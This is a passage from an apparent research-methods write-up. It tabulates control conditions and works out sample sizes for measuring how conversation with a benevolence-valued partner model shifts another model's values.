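| All live partners are similar and well above no partner | Drift from conversing or writing | Have the model write without a partner |
| The copy differs clearly from the neutral sibling | The copy's values matter, or the sibling leans to one side | Score the values in both partners' turns |
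| Benevolence and achievement partners move the score the same way | Drift, or a response to any firm partner | Compare both with the neutral sibling |
| The benevolence document matches the live partner, and both neutral conditions are low | Arguments, or repetition of a position | Remove the reasons from the document |
| Presenting a text as a conversation adds more for benevolence than for neutral content | Deference to the stated position | Keep the text and change the speaker |
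| A replay exceeds its human-written match only for the benevolence model | Wording specific to that model | Add writers, and try a focal model from another family |
| Live conversation exceeds a replay only for the benevolence model | How that model responds | Count the replayed turns that no longer fit |

A laboratory with a small budget can omit most of these conditions. To measure the broad effect, it needs only the benevolence model and a neutral sibling, on as many topics as it can afford. With 141 independent conversations per condition, or 282 in total, it can detect a 4-point effect.

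For the narrow effect, it should add human-written versions of both partners' turns and present them as conversations. With the invented scores, the result is

(20 − 13) − (6 − 4) = 5

The human-written versions keep the arguments and the speaker, so subtracting their results removes the effect of both. The laboratory needs documents only if it wants to know how much each contributes. Detecting a 5-point difference with these four conditions takes about 181 independent conversations per condition, or 724 in total, plus the writers' time. Replays take less work because they need no writers, but without the human-written versions they show only whether live response matters.
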